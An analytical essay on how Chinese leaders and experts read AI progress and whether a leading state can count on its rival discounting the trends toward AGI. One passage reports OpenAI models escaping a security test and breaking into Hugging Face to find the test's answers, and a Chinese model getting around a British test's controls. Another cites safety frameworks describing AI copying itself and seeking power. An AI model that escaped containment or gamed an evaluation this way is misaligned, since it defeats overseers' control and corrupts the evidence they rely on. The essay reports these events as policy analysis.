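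| They need too much data or computing power | Zheng; Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua | Partly overtaken: they are still expensive, but better algorithms get more from the same computing power |
| They do not know when they are wrong | Zheng | Open, although software can now catch the errors in formal proofs |
| They need to interact with the world | Tang, Huang | Open for physical work; mathematics did not require it |

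Zhu's narrow claim about parameters may be correct, but it was poor guidance for a government that wanted to know what American laboratories would achieve, because those laboratories could change how they built their models.

### The AGI-Next summit

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua and Zhipu brought leading model builders together in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of the discussion. The speakers took it for granted that language models worked, and talked about costs, chips and who would find the next method.

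Tang warned against reading too much into China's success with open models. Most American models are closed, he said, so the gap "might still be widening". He expected more scaling to bring more gains, but called it the "dumbest" way to get them. A company could go from 30 to 100 terabytes of training data, he said, spend one or two billion and get very little back. He therefore wanted to measure how much intelligence each unit of investment produces. He was also very confident that a major new method would appear during 2026.

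Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more impressed by the existing methods. He thought progress in AI for business showed no sign of slowing and needed only larger models and careful further training on real tasks, not radical invention. He also raised self-improvement before most of the public alarm about it. By his account, Claude had already written 95 percent of the code for its own project, so AI was in a sense helping to improve itself. He expected this change to be gradual rather than sudden.

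Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought progress was linear and people merely experienced it as explosive. His main worry was chips. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and said that American companies put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, while Qwen's team used most of theirs to serve customers. The 2020 formula doesn't account for this difference in use because it covers only the training run.

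The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years. Lin put it at 20 percent and called that very optimistic. Yao thought the probability "quite high", because Chinese teams can quickly reproduce whatever others discover.

Some of these views held up better than others over the rest of the year. The gap had not clearly widened by late November and was still close to its average since 2023. Li had said that agents could do one or two days of human work, and that people expected one or two weeks by the end of 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours is a little over three working days, so that expectation was too high. Lin's straight line looks less accurate still, because the speedup at Anthropic had begun three months before the summit, although nobody in the room could have known it.

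### Recursive self-improvement, as laboratory staff describe it

By autumn 2026, people at the American laboratories were reporting that AI had changed their work. Anthropic's staff described a twelvefold productivity gain to METR, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead. It found that people still ran the process but saw signs that AI would soon contribute more without them.

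A careful engineer would look for a measure that is harder to inflate than self-assessments. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. In one question, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, agents worth 40 percent of the staff multiply output by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. That is a large gain, but it is much closer to the 1.9 that METR found for Anthropic's actual progress than to twelvefold. The 1.7 and 1.9 figures come from different companies, and neither is precise.

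OpenAI also reported that the median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over a working year. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day, about twice the September figure. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory might find these numbers more alarming than the productivity claims. If AI speeds up research mainly for those who can run it on this scale, a laboratory that needs most of its chips for customers will fall behind even if its researchers are just as good.

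Experts outside the laboratories drew opposite conclusions from METR's report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who led the *AI 2027* scenario, as saying "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". A sceptic of such scenarios complained that the redacted report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is also alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Full access might not have settled the debate, since METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's remained very unsure what to make of it. McCandlish, who helped to fit the scaling laws of 2020, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

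They also disagree about what caused the speedup. METR mostly credits AI, while Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If spending is the main cause, the leading state is outspending everyone and will slow down when its spending does, but if AI is the main cause, a rival that waits may find the gap harder to close every month.

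### Proofs that anyone can check

A doubter can discount benchmark scores for several reasons. The model may have seen similar questions in training, the developer may have picked flattering tests, or the tests may reward matching familiar patterns. All three have been real problems, and Hannas and colleagues list pattern matching among the justified concerns.

A proof of a famous open problem removes most of the reasons to doubt a lab's reported results. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture central to understanding how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody had solved it before, so the model could not have memorised the answer. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which software checks every step against the rules of logic. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4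 million lines to 76,000. A mathematician in Beijing with the file can run the checker without trusting Anthropic. They would still have to confirm that the statement proved is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions, but that is much less work than reading 76,000 lines.

Zhu had named mathematical reasoning as something these models lacked by their nature. After the proof, his government would have good reason to be more careful the next time a scientist claims that models can never acquire some ability. But mathematics is the field where checking is easiest, and so where reinforcement learning should work best. The proof also does not show how much Alpoge contributed, what the computing cost or how quickly AI will improve. A critic can accept the result and still argue that models lack judgement or cannot run a factory.

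### Chips, schools and careers

Experts' interests, as well as the evidence, influence how they read the trends. Lin joked that the rich waste processors on training things that turn out to be useless, while the poor have to make their software and hardware work well together. He has a point, and Chinese laboratories have become very good at efficiency. But a scientist who cannot get 100,000 chips also has an interest in concluding that nobody needs them, and American laboratories that have raised billions to buy chips have the opposite interest.

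Schools of research compete for money as well. Zhu's institute exists to pursue an alternative to language models, and Zeng's group is building a rival system modelled on the brain. If scaling were enough, the case for funding either would be much weaker. This biases them against scaling, though their criticism could still be right. The same bias operates in America, where François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Chinese governments have backed more than one approach. Beijing's city plan of May 2023 had five items on general AI, four about large models and one about new paths, such as robots and brain-like systems. A government that funds several schools will hear several opinions, and each school will tend to present its own doubts or hopes as the state of the science.

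Career risk probably makes scientists and their colleagues who advise officials more cautious. Yao said that researchers in China prefer safe problems. They can usually master a method within months once someone has shown that it works, but few want to spend years on something that may be impossible. Advisers have a similar reason for caution, since wrongly predicting an intelligence explosion would embarrass them more than making the same mistake as everyone else. Scientists can also be expected to sound optimistic in public. Lin called the question about China's chances "dangerous", because a speaker at such an event is not supposed to be too discouraging. These scientists may be gloomier when they speak to officials in private.

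### The *PLA Daily* article

The clearest sign that Chinese military thinkers were taking AGI seriously was *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published on January 21, 2025, in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army. The article considered how human-level AI would change war. Both authors work at the National Defense University, which trains the army's most senior commanders. Hu Xiaofeng has held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the army's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

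The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that a factory or a hospital might use today, so foreigners can easily mistake a plan to spread ordinary AI for a bid for human-level machines. Rong and Hu write the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI", which the article's English translator takes as a sign that they mean the transformative kind. Their argument supports that interpretation, because they contrast today's AI, which many people regard as a way to improve existing weapons, with AGI, which they argue would speed up science and technology themselves.

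They also doubt that AGI would prevent war by making miscalculation rarer, because better predictions might make leaders overconfident and AGI's unpredictability would create new uncertainty. They expect it to favour attack so strongly that the best defence would be to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas. They don't trust it as the ultimate deterrent either. The threat loses much of its force if people keep the decision to fire, but people may be unable to control machines that make the decision for them. Because nobody has experience with such weapons, each side could easily overestimate the other. The article ends by urging readers to cooperate with AGI and to guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

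Rong and Hu thus accept that AI could transform the balance of power and that an enemy might use it against China, two of the beliefs a rival would need before it took drastic action. They do not discuss whether the United States is close to AGI. Their article contains no scaling data or dates, and it relies on foreign writers such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. A commentary by the newspaper's Ye Chaoyang, printed beneath the article, is more cautious about timing. Ye writes that every time people believe AI has come 90 percent of the way, they look back and find that it may barely have passed 10 percent.

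The article was a page 7 essay in a long-running series on AI and warfare, and it did not set policy. The newspaper's editors check that articles fit military and Party positions, so its publication shows that officers could discuss these ideas openly. Hu's standing makes it likely that senior people read it, but publication does not show that commanders agreed. The translator found no follow-up. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as buying AI systems, using DeepSeek's models and connecting AI to command networks. Secret work may have continued, but the published record contains one serious warning about AGI from two well-placed officers and no sign that the army reorganised around AGI.

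## What have Beijing and Washington concluded about each other?

China's civilian leaders have published far more about AI than its generals. Most of this writing concerns ordinary uses of AI and seldom names the United States, so outsiders disagree about what it shows. A statement's significance also depends on the rank of its source. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's roughly two dozen most senior leaders, states a priority, officials across the country have to act on it. But an essay in a Party journal may show only that the editors found its author's opinion acceptable.

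### General AI in Chinese plans

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and of an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The Chinese term can mean human-level AGI or general-purpose AI, and the Politburo's wording fits either meaning. According to ChinaTalk, China's top leaders had never used the term before.

State media usually explain a big announcement like this in the months that follow. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran an article that distinguished specialised AI from AI that can do several kinds of task, and said the latter was still in its "early stages". The industry ministry made the term a focus of a funding round, along with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. Its projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the clusters American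 companies were building. Officials are unlikely to have responded like this if they thought the Politburo had ordered a rush to build human-level AI.

Xi Jinping's own words leave similar room for argument. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi told the Politburo that China should 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a paper for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in one place and "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage" in another. The Chinese contains no word for "decisive", and its first half means getting in early. An American analyst looking for a Chinese bid for decisive advantage would find one in the first translation but not the second.

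In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy and government. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The science part includes automated research and engineering. American laboratories would see this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, but the State Council listed it as one application among many, in the same group as AI for the humanities.

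### Warnings about losing control

Chinese officials have also written about much more powerful AI, mostly as a danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces this to a safety framework of September 2024, which experts drew up under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The experts could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. A 2025 version added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, which is close to what Western writers call an intelligence explosion.

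By January 2026, the *People's Daily* had covered the subject. One of the newspaper's commentators talked to Zeng Yi, a brain-inspired AI researcher, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026). The commentator began by distinguishing general AI, which people discuss with enthusiasm, from superintelligence.

Xi took up the theme at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, asking how people should get along with thinking machines and insisting that AI stay under human control. The speech contained his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She thinks this could show a growing worry that AI might behave unpredictably, especially as Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary"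 ones, but she is not sure that Chinese leaders share the concerns of Western safety researchers. In an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, human control also meant that people keep their own judgement and power.

Later commentary gives some support to her doubts. In a December 1 *People's Daily* article, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, Zhang Hongshi (2026) groups inherent risks with application risks and gives false answers, data misuse and deepfakes as examples. Zhang puts loss of control under secondary risks, alongside malicious use. If other officials sort the risks the same way, "inherent" was probably not a coded reference to AI with goals of its own.

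Another contributor to the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, sees a real change in how Chinese leaders treat AI safety. Safety used to come near the end of their speeches, and when Chinese models were far behind, decision makers in China could treat the dangers of the most capable models as remote. Lu does not say whether the change comes from conviction or from a wish to look responsible abroad.

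In an article published on September 13, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned about human enemies with better AI. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) calls the article the most detailed and highest-level account so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks. Chen began with hostile forces who use AI to spread political rumours and threaten the Party's hold on power. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. According to Vanguardia's *El jefe de los servicios de inteligencia chinos advierte*, Chen also wrote that whoever uses algorithms to perceive, judge and strike more accurately will take the initiative on the battlefield.

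The Party's theory journal *Qiushi* went further on November 16. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a *Qiushi* article warning that, in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slower development. Some Chinese readers take its term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the article may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

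One way to judge the importance of the November warning, as in 2023, is to look at what state media published next. Zhang's article appeared two weeks later, and *Qiushi*'s website reposted it. Zhang quotes Xi's July speech at length but does not mention an intelligence explosion, AGI or superintelligence. One commentary by the head of a provincial academy proves little, but it gives no sign that the warning had become the official line.

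### Is China racing to AGI?

Whether China is racing to build advanced AI depends on what counts as a race. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic that used a demanding test. To count as racing, Chinese leaders must think that AI able to outdo people at essentially all cognitive work is likely within years, and must be investing accordingly.

Those who believe China is pursuing AGI could point to its 2017 plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and to the Politburo's 2023 wording on AI. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". DeepSeek's founder, who says the company's goal is AGI, had met both Xi and the premier. The Bank of China had promised a trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, and Alibaba had promised $52 billion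 over three.

The Skeptic converted those sums to annual spending. The Bank of China's money came to $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robots, new materials and much else, while the backers of Stargate, an American data centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year. Alibaba's came to $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024 alone. China had added more than a million AI chips that year, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small sites. Beijing had also made Baidu wait months for permission to release its chatbot. ChinaTalk found the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government.

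Johnson replied, in effect, that the two sides had posed a false choice because the Party wants both frontier research and wide use of AI. In his view, wide use brings growth and legitimacy, while research keeps open a path to AGI that China controls. His argument is a good reply to anyone who treats a plan that emphasizes factory robots as proof that Beijing doesn't care about AGI.

Johnson's method lets almost any Chinese AI policy count as evidence that China is pursuing AGI. He cites the 2017 plan's aim of AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but machine-learning researchers routinely use that phrase for systems that cope with unfamiliar data. He concedes that Xi's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term AGI but argues that it presupposed the ambition to build it. His strongest evidence is a programme Shanghai launched in April 2025, with its own list of AGI subfields, and contests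 in Inner Mongolia and Anhui that attracted more than 120 companies and 300 teams. These show official interest, but a provincial contest for new applications is far from an all-out effort to build AGI.

Slogans are weak evidence of whether Beijing is racing to AGI, because a government would use them either way. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is racing, and then hears Xi call for an early lead in AI. With invented numbers, a racing government might have a 95 percent chance of saying this, and a government that only wanted better factories might have a 90 percent chance. The analyst's estimate should then rise only to 21 percent. Suppose also that 60 percent of racing governments would visibly put their best chips into one project, but only 10 percent of the others would. Seeing that happen would raise the original 20 percent to 60, and looking carefully without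 finding it would lower it to 10.

ChinaTalk named a radical concentration of resources and a new tone in public statements as two signs that would change the assessment. The tone has since changed. On concentration, the Skeptic's claim that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips was true in early 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus had passed that number by November 2026. The estimate does not show whether those chips serve one project or thousands of customers, and American cloud companies still spend far more than Chinese ones.

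Chinese companies look more like they are racing than they used to. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. In November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that Zhipu's Tang Jie had called self-improvement a critical path to AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

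Evidence about the government still favours the Skeptic. In June 2026 a magazine that belongs to *Qiushi* published a set of essays titled *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("As AI gets stronger, what do we need more?"). One contributor, Yang Jianlei, describes AI as a tool, not a form of "digital life", and warns that mystifying it could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang also urges China to stop copying the Western habit of piling up chips and electricity, but admits that China lacks advanced training chips, so that shortage may partly explain the advice.

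Xi's support for open models, which he repeated in July, is harder to reconcile with the Believer's case. A government that expected its laboratories to produce a decisive weapon soon would not want them to give the model weights to everyone, including the Pentagon. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, also in the DigiChina forum, thinks the aim is to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to some open models. If it restricted the best ones, the Believer's case would be much stronger.

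### Four claims that people merge

Much of the quarrel comes from treating four different beliefs as one. The evidence that Chinese leaders hold each of them varies widely:

| Claim | Evidence that Beijing believes it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI is strategically vital | Xi's statements to the Politburo in 2018 and 2025, State Council plans, Chen's article | Very strong |
| AGI is near | Company founders say so, and Gao comes close; leaders give no date | Weak |
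| Superintelligence is possible | Safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025, the *Qiushi* article | Moderate |
| The United States seeks dominance through it | Chen and Xi object to American control of AI; some scholars go further | Strong for AI in general, weak for superintelligence |

The second row is the least certain. ChinaTalk's Believer suspects that Chinese officials play down their ambitions to avoid alarming Washington, and a government that was racing would have good reason to do so. Public texts could therefore understate what leaders think in private, but they would look the same if leaders had no strong view about AGI.

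On the third point, the frameworks show that Chinese experts take the danger seriously enough to write it down, but not that they expect it. A regulator can likewise require a dam to survive a thousand-year flood without expecting one soon.

Xi said in July that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen, the intelligence chief, warned that countries ahead in AI may invoke national security to impose technology controls, monopolise standards and build closed systems. Both men were complaining about American power over chips, markets and rules, and neither accused the United States of planning to build a superintelligence and subdue China with it.

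In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di says America pursues "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, as a quest for divine enlightenment and fears China will get there first. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* introduces an essay by Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who thinks Americans see a contest that demands absolute victory. Huang thinks China should aim for rough parity instead.

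But Di also expects America's AI bubble to burst. A Chinese official who agreed with him could believe that the United States wants dominance through superintelligence and still see no emergency, because they would expect the attempt to fail. The Chinese record includes the other beliefs that would justify drastic action, but not the belief that America is on course to succeed.

### What Washington has declared

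Beijing has more explicit material to work with. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A Chinese reader could reasonably find this alarming, since the original project built a bomb that the United States used three weeks after the first test. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation among growing calls for government involvement, and argues that superintelligence could give whoever controls it an "unmatched strategic advantage", which readers in Beijing could take as a statement of American aims. It also says that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, which readers in Washington could take as a reason to hurry.

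Many Americans describe the contest as defensive. Axios' *Trump's America-First AI risk* (2025) warned that if China gained a decisive advantage in AI, America's economic and military dominance "will evaporate". An observer in Beijing might notice that, in this account, America is defending its dominance.

American AI companies helped spread the story of a race, as Transformer has described, and some had commercial reasons to. A company that presents itself as the nation's champion can ask for lighter regulation and for limits on foreign competitors. OpenAI has claimed that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", presumably a reference to the 2017 plan. Qian thinks people who read China's plans this way mistake ambitions for achievements. She adds that Americans treat a few impressive Chinese examples as representative of the whole. The belief persists partly because so few people check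 it. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, has often heard clever people in the AI industry say they are not experts on China and then defend America's AI strategy with claims about what China will do.

The White House adopted the same language, calling its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On a visit to Ireland in September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead*, 2026). Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi, he ruled out both slowing AI development and cooperating with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

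These statements are harder to interpret than they look. In November, at a summit in Shenzhen chaired by Xi, Trump called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence". He uses "superintelligence", or SI, as his name for AI in general, so he was not claiming that America already had superintelligence in the literal sense. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* now uses the term the same way and explains that SI is commonly known as AI. A translator in Beijing faces the same problem that Americans have with 通用人工智能, and can make an ordinary boast about the AI industry sound like a declaration of intent.

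News reports differ on what else Trump said in that speech. The Daily Jagran and VOA report that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which would rule out international rules. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "robust regulation", which would rule out strict American rules as well. A Chinese analyst who read only the Business Standard version would think that Washington had rejected far more than it may have.

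Trump has also been inconsistent. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before the September summit he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. By late November he was talking about joint guardrails with Xi. Officials in Beijing could cite the September remarks as evidence that America is bent on dominance, or the November remarks as evidence against it.

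### Why a slowdown can look like containment

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that the industry slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The details of the proposal make it less attractive to China than an American slowdown should be to a country trying to close the gap.

In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. With a lead of seven months, American companies could delay by seven months in total. For them to delay by a year, Washington would first have to widen the lead by five months, and the obvious way to do that is to hold China back. Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", and under his plan extra time for safety in America comes largely from tighter controls on China.

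Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from US policy that the implicit answer is the larger the better. Beijing could see that as a promise to show restraint only after China has fallen permanently behind. In November, days before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to limit China's access to American-designed chips in five other countries, including Singapore and Brazil.

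Chinese officials and state media constantly object to these controls. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, argues that technical barriers and politicised cooperation only widen gaps and increase risk. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), opposes any country putting its own security above that of others. Infobae reports that Beijing has urged the United States not to exaggerate the dangers of AI. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told Infobae that Beijing sees AI safety "through a lens of rivalry" rather than as a shared humanitarian mission.

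None of these texts calls the slowdown itself containment. Chen's article appeared the day after Amodei's and, as Bloomberg notes, did not mention American calls to slow down. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, a late November editorial in the Party-owned Global Times, comes closest. It mocks Americans for debating whether to "arbitrarily slow" AI while China advances despite Washington's restrictions, and seems to treat the talk of danger as a sign of frustration at China's progress. It is reasonable to infer from Chinese officials' statements about chips and standards that they suspect containment, but they have not said this about Amodei's plan.

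Trump, by contrast, described the alarm about AI as a conspiracy that pleases only China, according to Vanguardia. Politicians in Washington can thus reject a slowdown as helping China, while those in Beijing can reject it as a way to keep China behind.

### How each side's words become the other's evidence

OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They had apparently worked out that the answers to the test might be there. How people interpret the accident depends heavily on what they are looking for. Those worried about a decisive advantage would be struck that American AI could already carry out such an attack unaided.

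Chinese commentators drew other lessons. Zhong accepted that loss of control was a real risk, and blamed American neglect of safety. Meng Fanzhe (2026), writing in the *People's Daily*, pointed out in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Harnessing the fine steed of AI") that closed models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because of their safety restrictions, so its engineers had used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Meng saw the episode as an argument for open models and for Chinese leadership in governing AI. Neither writer treated it as a sign that the United States was pulling ahead. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around the controls of a British government test.

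Chen's ministry saw similar abilities as a threat and concluded that China needed stronger Party control and more self-reliance. American hawks can in turn quote his line about taking the initiative on the battlefield. According to Vanguardia, Chen used the line to support his argument that China must keep developing AI, safely, or risk losing the technological race to the United States.

American warnings about AI also reach Chinese readers. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that in September *Global Times* relayed an Axios story in which three Anthropic researchers feared that AI might destroy humanity within the decade, and that a second state outlet, Guangming Online, reposted it. A Chinese reader could take the story as an admission that AI is dangerous, or as evidence that Anthropic expects its own models to become extraordinarily powerful very soon.

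Thompson sets out the American argument in four steps: America must slow down; it can't unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. The third step is a guess about Chinese intentions, and most people who rely on it have not studied them. An official in Beijing could make the same argument with the names reversed and less guesswork, because the American president has said publicly that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

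## Can the leading state count on its rival to discount the trends?

A leading state that races for a decisive AI advantage can probably count on some delay before its rival responds, but it can't safely assume that the rival will take the threat seriously only when it is too late to act. Chinese officials have warned about superintelligence without showing that they expect the United States to build it soon, and governments can take years to act even on good warnings. However, a sufficient lead would also take time to build, and the work would become harder to overlook as it succeeded.

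### The case for relying on a sceptical rival

Beijing's record gives the leading state some reason to expect that China will discount the trends. Kyle Chan of the RAND Corporation found in February 2026 that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI, according to *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. Officials have spent years promoting AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and many have targets and budgets tied to that work. To change course, they would have to take scarce chips from companies that are using them to serve customers.

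If the rival's leaders became worried about the trends, the shortage of chips and memory would also limit their response for some time, because factories for both take years to build.

Meanwhile, Patell and Guest note, a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. Suppose the leading state starts seven months ahead and then speeds up to 1.9 times the old pace, the figure METR found for Anthropic, while its rival continues at the old pace. In a year the leading state makes 22.8 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the rival makes 12, so the lead grows from 7 months to 17.8. If the rival then takes another year to mobilise, the lead reaches almost 29 months before the new effort has any effect.

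Released models show no such growth so far. If Chinese developers had kept to the old pace after October 2025, their models would have trailed American ones by about ten months in November 2026. The gap was six to seven months, so Chinese progress has probably sped up too. Chinese developers may have copied American methods or used AI in their own research. The comparison is imperfect because METR's figure covers one company and includes models that the company has not released.

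The bureaucracy may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. Johnson (2025) describes a "new national system" in which the state already builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards for testing models, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance apply breakthroughs on a large scale. Johnson's claim that AGI is central to Chinese strategy is doubtful, but if China's leaders did come to fear American AI, they could redirect these existing institutions rather than build new ones.

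### Predictions that Beijing would wake up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for an American race to superintelligence in a 2024 essay. He expected Beijing to recognize the importance of AGI eventually and then compete with enormous effort, partly by stealing American algorithms, so his plan did not depend on Chinese ignorance. "China isn't at all out of the game yet," he wrote, in a passage that *Against racing to AGI* quotes.

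In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, China starts taking AI progress seriously in mid-2026, and its government gathers the country's AI research around one company, which the scenario calls DeepCent.

In mid-2026 there was no visible sign that China had pooled its best chips and researchers in one guarded project. On June 1, *Red Lines* (2026), an American study of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems, many of which were cheap to use or free to download. Later that year, Xi's July speech on keeping AI under human control and the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion both treated very advanced AI mainly as a danger.

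The scenario was therefore wrong about consolidation, or at least too early. Still, "waking up" can mean noticing the idea of superintelligence, believing that it is close, or reorganising the country around it. Chinese officials have clearly noticed the idea. The public record does not show that they think superintelligence is close, though a secret programme could have escaped notice.

Chinese readers also had easy access to the scenario itself. Arguments that persuade people in Washington to hurry are usually available in Beijing too. In this case, Sina Finance, a large financial site, published a summary within a day, although it left out everything about China. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew more than 155,000 views. Some users dismissed the scenario as half science fiction, while others took it more seriously because of Daniel Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster.

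### The symmetry argument

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, build a case against racing on this point. They don't try to show that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. They ask what follows if the people who want a race are right about that:

1. The leading state hurries because it thinks the first state with superintelligence could overpower all the others, and that coming second would be intolerable.
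2. It also thinks that its rival understands this and wants to get there first. Otherwise it would have nobody to race against.
3. But a rival that understands this will see the leading state's project as a threat to its own survival.
4. The rival then has strong reasons to steal from the project or to stop it, and it must act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it could no longer resist.

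They see only three conditions under which a state could race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not know what superintelligence would mean, but then the main reason for racing disappears. The leading state might hide its progress, but a huge project leaves traces in its energy use, supply chains and staff movements. Or the rival might expect to win, and so prefer not to risk an attack. That would require a very close race, in which neither side could spare time for safety.

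Tight security doesn't solve the problem either. It can stop the rival from keeping up by stealing from the project, but the rival then has one less peaceful way to protect itself and more reason to consider force.

Katzke and Futerman dismiss the first condition too quickly. A state might, without contradicting itself, hurry because it expects its rival to see the danger in five years and wants to finish before then. A government might also want dominance for its own sake, which Katzke and Futerman rule out by assuming that states mainly seek security. They give good reason to think that an attentive rival would eventually see the danger, but they don't say how soon.

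The speed of progress is therefore very important. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap in capability, because if progress were gradual, other states could keep up or see that they were losing in time to intervene. A sudden leap leaves the least time both for a sceptical rival to change its mind and for the developer to learn how to control the new AI. The leading state therefore has its best chance of surprising its rival when the risk of losing control of its AI is highest.

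### Where the symmetry breaks down

The two sides don't see the same evidence. American laboratories have unreleased models and private measurements, and could become convinced of a coming breakthrough months before anyone in Beijing. The American government has less of this advantage, since it does not own the laboratories. It would also struggle to act on private evidence in secret, because a president who wanted Congress to pay for a vast project would have to explain why, and Chinese officials would hear the explanation. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a state which races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary.

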